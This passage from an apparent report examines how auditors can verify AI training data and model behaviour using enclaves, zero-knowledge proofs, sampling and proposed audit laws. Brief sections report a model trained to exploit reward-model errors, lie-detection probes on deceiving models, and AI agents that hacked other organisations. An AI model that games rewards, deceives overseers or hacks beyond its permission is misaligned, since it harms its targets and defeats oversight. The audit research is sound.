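All these trials protected model weights and test questions, but none searched a training dataset. A text search should be easier, since it doesn't need a GPU or the model.

### Zero-knowledge audits

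A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The statement is public, and the evidence for it, which *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) calls the witness, stays private. For the books, the statement could be "the dataset with this hash contains none of these works", and the witness would be the dataset. A developer with valid evidence can always produce a proof that the auditor will accept, and a developer without it cannot. The developer does the calculation on its own machines, but the auditor does not have to trust them or their chips.

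*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* applied this idea to AI training in 2024 with a system called ZkAudit. It has three parts:

- **Commitment.** The developer publishes a commitment to each item in its training data, for example a hash. It cannot change an item later without the change becoming detectable.
- **Proof of training.** The developer trains the model in an order set by a public source of random numbers. It publishes proofs that each step followed from the last and used the committed data, together with a commitment to the final weights.
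- **Proof of the audit result.** The auditor chooses a calculation, such as a search for a certain picture. The developer runs it on the committed data and weights, and publishes the result with a proof that it ran the calculation correctly.

Anyone who owns a file can calculate its plain hash and look for it in the published list, so a developer that wants to hide its sources has to mix a secret random number into each hash.

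Waiwitlikhit and colleagues tested ZkAudit on small image classifiers, with datasets of 1,020 to 15,557 images, and on a simple film recommender. For one of the classifiers, proving a single training step on one image took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the precision of the arithmetic. Checking the proof took about a hundredth of a second. Proving a whole training run cost as little as $282 for a model within 1% of normal accuracy.

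A copyright audit using ZkAudit proved that every picture in a set of flower photographs differed sufficiently from a rights holder's picture. The audit cost $108, about ten cents per image. The researchers had fine-tuned existing image models, so the proofs did not cover the data used to train the original models. A developer that uses ZkAudit must also reveal its model's architecture, which many large developers keep secret.

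Nobody appears to have extended the method to training a large language model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early efforts by researchers to formalise and prototype proofs of training. It covers Kaizen, which combines the proofs of many training steps more efficiently, and Confidential-PROFITT, which proves that a developer trained a decision tree under fairness rules. A decision tree is far simpler than a large language model.

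### Provable inference

Proofs about a model's answers have advanced much faster than proofs about its training. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary use. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) described them as prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. In November, Anthropic and its academic partners released FlashProve, which can prove that answers came from Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters.

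Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that users cannot currently check that an answer came from the model the developer names. A routing service might have substituted a cheaper model, or an attacker might have altered the text. Auditors face the same problem, which FlashProve is meant to address. The provider commits to one exact set of weights and can then prove, without revealing the weights, that they produced a given answer.

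Pogorelec (2026) gives performance figures for FlashProve in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The commitment takes about 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. One H100 can then prove about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Proving takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested, which is too much for every conversation but practical for an audit. The limit for one request is 1,024 tokens, well under a thousand words, according to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026).

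The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is sound and keeps the weights secret. According to Pogorelec, the proof does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

Suppose an auditor tests a chatbot with ten passages from each of the 50,000 books and wants to be sure that the same model gave all 500,000 answers. If every request used the full 1,024 tokens, one H100 would need about 54 days to prove them all, and the proofs would take up more than nine terabytes. But FlashProve can prove answers after they are given, so the auditor could collect all the answers before requesting proofs for 5,000 chosen at random. If the developer had used a different model for one answer in a thousand, the auditor would have a more than 99% chance of detecting this.

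Developers have their own reasons to adopt such proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* notes that the proofs can help a company detect insiders who tamper with its models. Auditors benefit mainly by being able to link their findings to the product people actually use. FlashProve proves which weights produced an answer but not how the developer made them, so it does not help directly with claims about training data.

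Enclaves still need much less computation than zero-knowledge proofs for large jobs. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends full zero-knowledge proofs for occasional audits whose evidence others will want to recheck without trusting any hardware, and enclaves where the parties trust the hardware.

### A random sample or a full search

An auditor can reduce the work by checking a random sample. If a share *f* of the documents comes from a banned collection, a random sample of *n* documents contains at least one of them with probability

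1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

With *f* = 0.1% and *n* = 3,000, the probability is about 95%.

The share depends on how the developer divides the text. Suppose the dataset consists of ten billion passages of 500 words each. A book of 100,000 words fills 200 passages, so the 50,000 books make up ten million passages, or 0.1% of the total. If each book were instead a single document among ten billion, their share would be 0.0005%, and the auditor would have to draw about 600,000 documents to be equally sure of finding one.

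| Books in the data | Share of passages | Chance that 3,000 passages include one from the books | Passages needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 0.1% | 95% | 3,000 |
| 500 | 0.001% | 3% | 300,000 |
| 1 | 0.000002% | 0.006% | 150 million |

If the auditor finds nothing in 3,000 passages, the books probably make up less than 0.1% of the data, but the dataset could still contain hundreds of them. The developer must not choose the sample, so a public source of random numbers could select the passages after the developer has committed to the dataset.

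A full search would find even a single book, provided enough of its text survived data cleaning. Ten billion passages of 500 words come to five trillion words, or roughly 30 terabytes. An enclave reading one gigabyte per second would finish in a little over eight hours, and ten enclaves splitting the work would finish in under an hour. Sampling inside an enclave would save some machine time but do little for secrecy, since nobody sees the text either way.

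Sampling is more useful in a data room, where people have to read the documents, and in a zero-knowledge audit, where each item adds to the cost. At ten cents per item, the price for the flower photographs, proving a search of ten billion passages would cost $1 billion, compared with $300 for a sample of 3,000. The price for text could be very different, but the full search would still cost millions of times as much as the sample.

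### Was the model trained on this dataset?

An enclave's signed statement covers only the files that the developer supplied. A developer that had trained on the books could delete them from a copy of the dataset, submit the copy, and receive a genuine certificate that the copy contains none of them. A zero-knowledge search has the same weakness unless the developer also proves that it trained the model on the committed data. ZkAudit includes such a proof, but not for models of this size.

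In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) looked for methods that would suit large models. They define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as any protocol that lets a developer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits in advance to the random seed, the number from which the training software derives its random choices. A developer that could pick the seed afterwards would have more freedom to invent a training history that fits the weights.

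Their other method relies on temporary overfitting. A model is unusually good at predicting text it has just been trained on, but it loses some of this advantage as training continues. A verifier with saved intermediate versions of the model can therefore test whether each version had recently been trained on a particular document. In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught a wide variety of attempts to cheat, including all attacks known from earlier research on a related method called proof of learning.

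This is easier for documents the developer admits using than for documents it denies using. An auditor who has the 50,000 books could test each saved version for a sudden improvement on them. That would probably expose a developer that had trained on all the books in one batch shortly before saving a version. Books spread over months of training would be much harder to detect this way, especially if the developer saved few versions.

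The auditor could also rerun part of the training with the declared data and compare the result with the next saved version. Even with the correct data, reruns rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The auditor would therefore have to allow some difference, and a developer might be able to hide a small amount of extra data within it. Rerunning part of a large training run is also expensive, and the auditor would need the weights and training code unless the rerun took place in an enclave.

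In principle, the developer could train the model inside enclaves from the start, so that the hardware signed a record of the data that went in and the weights that came out. Schnabl and colleagues think their protocol could accommodate fine-tuning. But fully training a leading model takes many thousands of chips, and in 2025 they noted that the GPU enclaves they considered could not span several GPUs. Trask and colleagues also warn that secrets could leak from a large cluster through the timing of messages between its chips.

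These methods work best if the developer prepares for them before training, which is no longer possible for models already on sale. A much simpler precaution is for the developer to publish a single hash of the complete dataset and training logs when training ends. The hash would take very little work to produce and reveal nothing about the data mixture, but it would prevent a developer sued two years later from secretly removing the books before an inspection. It would not prevent a developer from leaving the books out of the records in the first place.

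### Trust in hardware and fixed questions

With an enclave, the developer no longer has to trust the auditor to keep its secrets, but both have to trust the company that made the hardware. Researchers have repeatedly found ways to break enclaves. Some of these attacks require physical access to the machine, so an auditor has good reason to prefer a neutral data centre to the developer's own building.

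The two sides could run the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues point out that anyone who doubts the result could then rely on whichever manufacturer they trust. But each additional enclave increases the risk of a leak, because breaking any one of them could expose the secrets. A developer might accept that risk for a sample of its data, but is unlikely to accept it for its most valuable weights.

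Zero-knowledge proofs avoid the dependence on hardware but, like enclaves, require the auditor to choose the question in advance. Some of the most useful discoveries in audits came from reading material nobody had asked about, such as the part of the DNA program FST that left out data, or from following up an unclear answer, as METR did with Anthropic. Every follow-up question in an enclave needs a new program and another round of approval.

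A search program can also fail without anyone noticing. If the developer removed all punctuation from its training data but the auditor left it in the books, many of the fingerprints would not match, and the enclave might report a count of zero. In a data room, the auditor would see the difference after opening a few files. The mock dataset is supposed to prevent such mistakes, but the developer makes it, so it may not match the real data. A sensible auditor would also have the program search for a few texts that the developer admits using, such as certain Wikipedia articles. If the program doesn't find those either, its count of zero is not evidence that the books are absent.

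The results themselves can reveal secrets. A single count of books reveals very little, but an auditor who could ask for separate counts for thousands of websites and archives would learn most of the data mixture. The developer can limit the number of questions or insist on one combined result.

A common alternative is differential privacy, which adds enough random noise to a result that nobody can tell whether any one item was in the data. This works well for estimating how much of a dataset is in Polish, but not for telling an author whether the dataset includes a particular novel, because the noise would hide that.

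### Legal barriers that remain

Copying a work inside an enclave may still count as copying under copyright law. When the developer sends its dataset to a rented machine, it makes another complete copy of every work, and encryption does not change who owns the copyright. The search program then makes temporary copies in memory. Nobody reads any of these copies, which should help a fair use argument, but the auditor may still need one of the copyright exceptions.

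The developer can avoid the extra copy by running the enclave on its own servers, next to the data. This is the safest arrangement under copyright law, but it is the least secure for the auditor because the developer has physical access to the machine. A neutral data centre in a country with a broad copyright exception, such as Japan, might be a reasonable compromise.

A zero-knowledge audit is simpler for the auditor, who receives only a proof and none of the training data. The auditor still needs lawful copies of the 50,000 books, or fingerprints someone else has made from them. The developer has to process its own files to produce the proof. If it got those files from a pirate library, its copies may infringe copyright whatever it uses them for.

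Neither method overrides a licence that permits the developer to use a publisher's archive only for training. A confidentiality clause should cause less trouble, since the contents stay hidden, but the result could reveal a licensing deal that the parties had kept secret. Privacy law also still applies. Under the GDPR, searching personal data with a program counts as processing it, even inside an enclave.

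These methods weaken the trade secret argument against an audit. A developer offered an enclave search cannot plausibly object that the auditor might memorise its data mixture and take it to a competitor. But it can still claim that the number of books is a secret, or decline to take part.

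## How much access an audit needs, and proposals for a right to it

A developer that declines to open its files can argue that auditors do not need them because anyone can test the product. Recent experiments help show when such testing is enough. Some US legislators want to require audits and give auditors a legal right to the material they need.

### Three simulated audits

Goyal and colleagues simulated audits to see how far access to a model's internals, queries and computing power can replace one another. Each simulated auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the model the probe could see, how many answers it had and how large the probe was. They ran every combination 64 times.

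At the lowest level of access, the probe received only the model's answer. The next level added the scores behind the answer, such as the probability of each word. Higher levels added the activations of the model's hidden layers, starting with the layer nearest the output.

| Task | Models audited | Amount of data | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | Average error |
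| Detect a manipulated answer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | AUROC |
| Detect a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | AUROC |

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen lie or manipulated answer a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

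A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a hiring tool recommends 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 0.10. More queries cut the average error in measuring the gap by 0.04 to 0.10 when the probe was reasonably large, and a larger probe cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, as one would expect, since the gap is a property of the model's outputs. An auditor could measure the hiring tool's gap to within about 19 percentage points using 100 test applications, half from each sex, and to within about two points using 10,000. A developer that limits queries therefore harms this kind of audit more than one that withholds the weights.

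In the manipulation task, the developer answers a query with the model's output for a different input. For example, a lender might report the model's decision on a similar applicant of another race. When the probe was given only the yes-or-no answer, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50 however many queries or parameters it had. Averaged over all the budgets, access to the scores added 0.08 to the AUROC, the last hidden layer 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Even full access brought the average to only about 0.69. A dishonest developer could also fake the activations, though Goyal and colleagues think this is harder than changing an answer. A cryptographic proof like FlashProve's might be a better defence.

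For the lie-detection task, the researchers used transcripts in which some of the models had instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model got wrong a statement that it otherwise answered correctly. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised AUROC by 0.13 on average, and each further layer raised it by 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, slightly below the 0.92 it reached with 100 transcripts and one layer. It scored 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one layer. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. Mistral was the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

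The probes did much worse on kinds of lie they were not trained on. With full access and the most data, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, in which a model under pressure gives a different answer from its usual one, more access to hidden layers made the results worse, probably because the probe had learned details specific to the kind of lie used in training. An auditor with deep access may therefore be confident in a wrong result if the probe was trained on the wrong examples.

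### What the simulations leave out

The classifiers in two tasks had only five inputs, so the figures are weak evidence about a commercial hiring tool. The researchers also needed to know the right answers to train the probes, and a real auditor seldom has a set of confirmed lies from the model under test. Some charts show the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor would not know which run that was.

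The study may also understate what an auditor can do with answers alone. The lie-detection probe received a compressed count of the words and word fragments in each question and reply, so it could not read the transcripts as a person would. Goyal and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound, accepting that other methods could do better with the same resources. A method that makes better use of the text might narrow the gap between black-box access and access to one hidden layer.

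Most importantly for intellectual property disputes, the experiments varied access to activations but not to training data, code or documents. The researchers suggest extending the method to these. Until someone does, auditors cannot use it to estimate how many queries would be worth as much as a search of the training data for the 50,000 books.

### Anthropic's auditing game

An auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025 did give some teams access to training data. The company's researchers first trained a language model with the hidden objective of exploiting errors in the reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training. Four teams then investigated the model without being told about the objective. The three teams with the weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only query the model, did not.

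One team's failure is weak evidence that queries alone could never have been enough, since the team may have been unlucky or less skilled. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so their success does not show which mattered more. They searched the training data as well as studying the model's internals, so developers who offer white-box access to the model but withhold the training data may not be giving auditors enough.

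Whether a developer is right that less intrusive access is enough therefore depends on what is being audited. The claim is well supported for discrimination in a model's outputs, provided the developer allows enough queries. The simulation contradicts it for manipulated answers. In an audit for lies, a developer could reasonably run the model itself and hand over the activations from one hidden layer instead of the weights. But neither experiment supports offering queries instead of a search of the data to check that certain books are absent from it.

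The test that Cen and colleagues propose would let a developer in court offer a functionally equivalent substitute. A simulation could show whether the substitute is equivalent, but it requires every level of access, so normally only the developer could run it on its own model. A judge or regulator could ask a developer that offers less access to run the simulation and disclose the results.

### Four levels of assurance

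Brundage and colleagues propose matching access to the confidence an audit should give. They define four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the audit could still miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, chains of thought, a few internal documents | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
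| AAL-2 | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, subsets of training data, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Years | All models' weights, the training data, authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | The above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

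They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year and AAL-3 perhaps in early 2027, if investment began soon. METR's assessment of Anthropic that autumn had some features of AAL-2, including its length and interviews with staff.

The levels are less suited to a narrow factual claim. An AAL-2 auditor gets only subsets of the training data, and these could easily omit a few hundred of the 50,000 books. AAL-3 includes the whole dataset, but also years of monitoring that a search for books does not require. A better audit for such a claim would combine AAL-3 access to one dataset with the duration and price of AAL-1.

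To protect secrets, auditors would work in secure environments, either on monitored devices or at the developer's offices. These environments should also prevent the developer from watching the tests. Brundage and colleagues want confidentiality agreements backed by liability and professional sanctions, and safe harbours for auditors who follow best practice. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse inference. But the proposal has no legal force by itself, so a developer could still refuse to hire an auditor.

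### The Illinois law

Illinois has turned part of this idea into law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of leading AI developers. According to Latham & Watkins, the requirement applies to frontier model developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

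The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety framework provisions, reports on compliance, and makes recommendations (DLA Piper, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer must give the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, but Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer may impose security and confidentiality rules.

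Cooley (2026) sees the law as a shift from making companies document their risk management to making them show that it works. New York nearly adopted a similar requirement first. Its legislature initially passed one in the RAISE Act, but according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the requirement was dropped during months of negotiations under heavy industry influence.

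Audit laws already exist for narrower subjects. New York City requires employers to have automated hiring tools audited for bias each year and to publish a summary. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, so the auditor needs records of outcomes more than access to the tool's internals. The fairness simulation suggests that limited access is reasonable for this kind of audit.

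### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a federal bill on frontier AI, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would require two kinds of audit. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, would need an annual audit of compliance with its own safety framework. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over the same period, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Department of Commerce.

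A verification organisation would judge both whether the developer follows its precautions and whether they are adequate. It would report at least every six months, and the department could order additional assessments to reproduce the organisation's findings. That power would address a weakness of METR's November assessment, which outsiders could not repeat.

| Question | Brundage and colleagues | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act: annual audit | FRONTIER Act: verification organisation |
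|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies? | Accredited auditors, from AAL-2 up | Third party with no financial interest in the developer | The same, with expertise in frontier-model safety | Licensed organisation independent of the AI industry |
| What must the developer show? | Depends on the level | All materials reasonably necessary | Necessary materials, records, staff and systems | The same, for continuous assessment |
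| Where? | Secure environment or company premises | Subject to the developer's security rules | On its premises, if the developer insists | Subject to reasonable, narrowly tailored rules |
| What duty of confidence? | Contract, liability and professional sanctions | Developer's confidentiality rules | Developer's confidentiality rules | Rules narrowly tailored to protect secrets |
| What protection from intellectual property claims? | Safe harbours, on conditions | A state cannot waive federal copyright claims | None | None; immunity covers other losses |
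| What may the public see? | Summary or redacted report | High-level summary | Summary and redacted report | The same, with official review of disputed redactions |
| What follows a refusal? | Adverse inference | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Up to $1 million a day | Up to $1 million a day |
| Status | Proposal | Law; audits from 2028 | Bill | Bill |

In Illinois, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue at which the audit duty begins, so a developer might prefer to pay it rather than comply, unless a court counted each day as a separate violation. The federal bill does count each day, so a year of refusal could cost $365 million.

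Both kinds of federal auditor could see trade secrets, but during the annual audit the developer could restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. The bill does not require these restrictions to be reasonable, and a court rejected similar ones in the New Jersey DNA case. Verification organisations would be more protected, because restrictions on them must be narrowly tailored and their reports must describe any material limit on access.

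The rules on redaction differ in the same way. If a federal or participating state official thinks that a developer has removed too much from a verification organisation's report, the department must review the redaction within 30 days. The provisions on the annual audit are less clear. One gives the department the audit report only in redacted form, while another requires the developer to send the department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts before publication.

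Neither federal audit would help with the 50,000 books. The bill concerns catastrophic risks, such as an AI system contributing to more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage, and auditors may demand only what they need to assess those risks. They could perhaps search the training data for weapons research that the developer says it removed. Auditors would have to rely on fair use for any copying, because the immunity for verification organisations covers losses from a catastrophic risk, not claims by novelists.

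Incidents in 2026 strengthened the case for compulsory audits. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned how AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other organisations only because the companies chose to disclose it. Goyal and colleagues add that California's SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, and that the outside investigators could not query the main model involved. With a right of access, the investigators could have asked to query it.

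The bill has made little visible progress. In early September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no action after the bill's referral to two House committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that a co-sponsor wanted a committee to take it up that month. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the AI bills committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor. Like the TRAIN Act, the bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

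If Congress passed the bill, the federal audits would replace the Illinois ones. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists the Illinois, California and New York laws among those the bill is meant to displace. This may help explain why some developers favour it. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that a top OpenAI executive supports the bill.

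### The comparison with financial auditing

Advocates of a right of access often point to accountants, who read the confidential records of competing companies every year. In the UK, the Companies Act 2006 entitles an auditor to see a company's books at any time and to demand explanations from its staff. Knowingly giving the auditor materially false information is a crime. US law works less directly, by requiring listed companies to file audited accounts, which the authorities generally do not accept if the auditor could not get enough evidence.

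In a financial audit, the public sees the accounts and a short opinion but almost none of the evidence behind the opinion. The auditor's duty of confidence protects the company's secrets. A law on AI audits could work the same way. It would be easier to defend against a takings claim than a law requiring publication, because the company's information would remain a trade secret.

Brundage and colleagues cite two auditing standards as precedents for drawing an adverse inference when a company refuses access. The standards are milder than that. An accountant who cannot get enough evidence must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, but does not conclude that the accounts are false. This approach also seems fairer to AI developers, because a refusal may protect a genuine secret. The lack of an opinion would have to carry a penalty, as it does for listed companies, or developers could refuse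 access with little consequence.

The analogy with financial auditing is also weak because accountants apply detailed rules that their client did not write. The annual audits in Illinois and under the federal bill mainly check whether a developer follows its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework can pass easily. The federal bill would at least let the Department of Commerce set minimum requirements.

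Accountants also start from records that companies have to keep. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that without records made at the time, oversight begins too late. The audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act require developers to keep reports and supporting material, but set no similar rule for training logs. An accountant can check a bank balance with the bank, but an AI auditor can rarely ask an outsider what went into a training run. The auditor could ask a publisher about licensed data, but would be unlikely to get a pirate library to confirm a download.

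A statute that orders a developer to open its training data to an auditor overrides the developer's secrecy, but it would need a separate exception to let the auditor copy the copyrighted works in that data. Financial audits seldom raise this problem, because an accountant can examine a company's invoices without copying other people's copyrighted works on a large scale. Congress could add an exception limited to copies made for the audit and deleted afterwards.

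### Leaks to rivals

Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, because findings could reveal trade secrets. Financial auditors pose the same risk in principle, but last year's sales figures are less useful to a competitor than a training method. AI also has few leading developers and few qualified auditors, so one organisation may well audit several rivals.

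Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already share sensitive information with possible buyers, who appoint "clean teams" to handle it and keep them away from decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. An AI auditor could likewise assign separate staff to each developer. The paper also notes that thieves have stolen research secrets from at least two leading AI companies. Developers therefore face leaks even without auditors, though this doesn't mean that more people should have access.

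The developer's own staff could also do the most sensitive work. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal auditors who report directly to the company's board. They find that an in-house team exposes fewer secrets than an outside firm but raises more doubts about independence. They also consider a mixed team, in which a chief auditor employed by the company could decide which outside specialists see what. This arrangement would suit a board that wants reassurance better than it would suit an outsider who distrusts the company, such as a novelist.

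The experiments suggest that a more practical safeguard is to grant only the access that improves the audit. If one hidden layer is enough to detect most lies, the auditor doesn't need to hold the weights for that purpose. A developer that makes this argument should also pay for more queries and computing power. The federal bill's access provisions mention materials, records, staff and systems, but they set no minimum for queries or computing power.

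### Captured auditors

An auditor chosen and paid by the developer has a reason to be lenient. Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other services, and failed to stop the fraud that destroyed the company. The FRONTIER Act would forbid payments that depend on the results of an annual audit and would require the department to check that verification organisations are independent of the industry, but the developer would still choose among them. For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the developer to pay.

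A verification organisation could lose its licence if a model it had approved proved unsafe, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended adequate remedies. This gives it a strong incentive to report faults. The immunity from lawsuits weakens that incentive, since victims could sue only over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Supporters could reply that no small organisation would accept the work if it might owe damages for a catastrophe. A cap on damages would address that concern and preserve more of the incentive.

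Politicians can put pressure on auditors too. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, an independent division of the Commerce Department, were asked to report informally to a White House office. The bill would have the same department license verification organisations. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) notes that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on AI risk. A government that disliked an evaluator's views could treat such ties as a lack of independence.

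Developers may also influence the standards that auditors apply. According to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the industry. If they did, even an honest auditor could do little more than confirm that a company meets rules the company helped write. Brundage and colleagues describe outside auditors who would answer to a separate body that has government-approved standards and can revoke their accreditation.

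### The cost to small developers

A $300,000 audit would take 15% of the revenue of a company that earns $2 million a year. For a company at the Illinois threshold of $500 million, even a $600,000 audit would take only about 0.1%. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the sponsors answer the cost objection by saying the duties vary with the size of the developer.

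The thresholds work well for catastrophic risks if only a few wealthy companies can build the most capable models. They fit copyright and discrimination less well, because a small company can also train on pirated books or sell a biased hiring tool. Small developers could instead face cheaper audits of specific claims. An outcome audit of a hiring tool mostly needs queries or past decisions. Searching a dataset for 50,000 books takes a few hours of machine time once the auditor has a program and lawful access to the data. The developer would still have to keep the dataset and its logs, but that costs far less than an annual inspection of the whole company.
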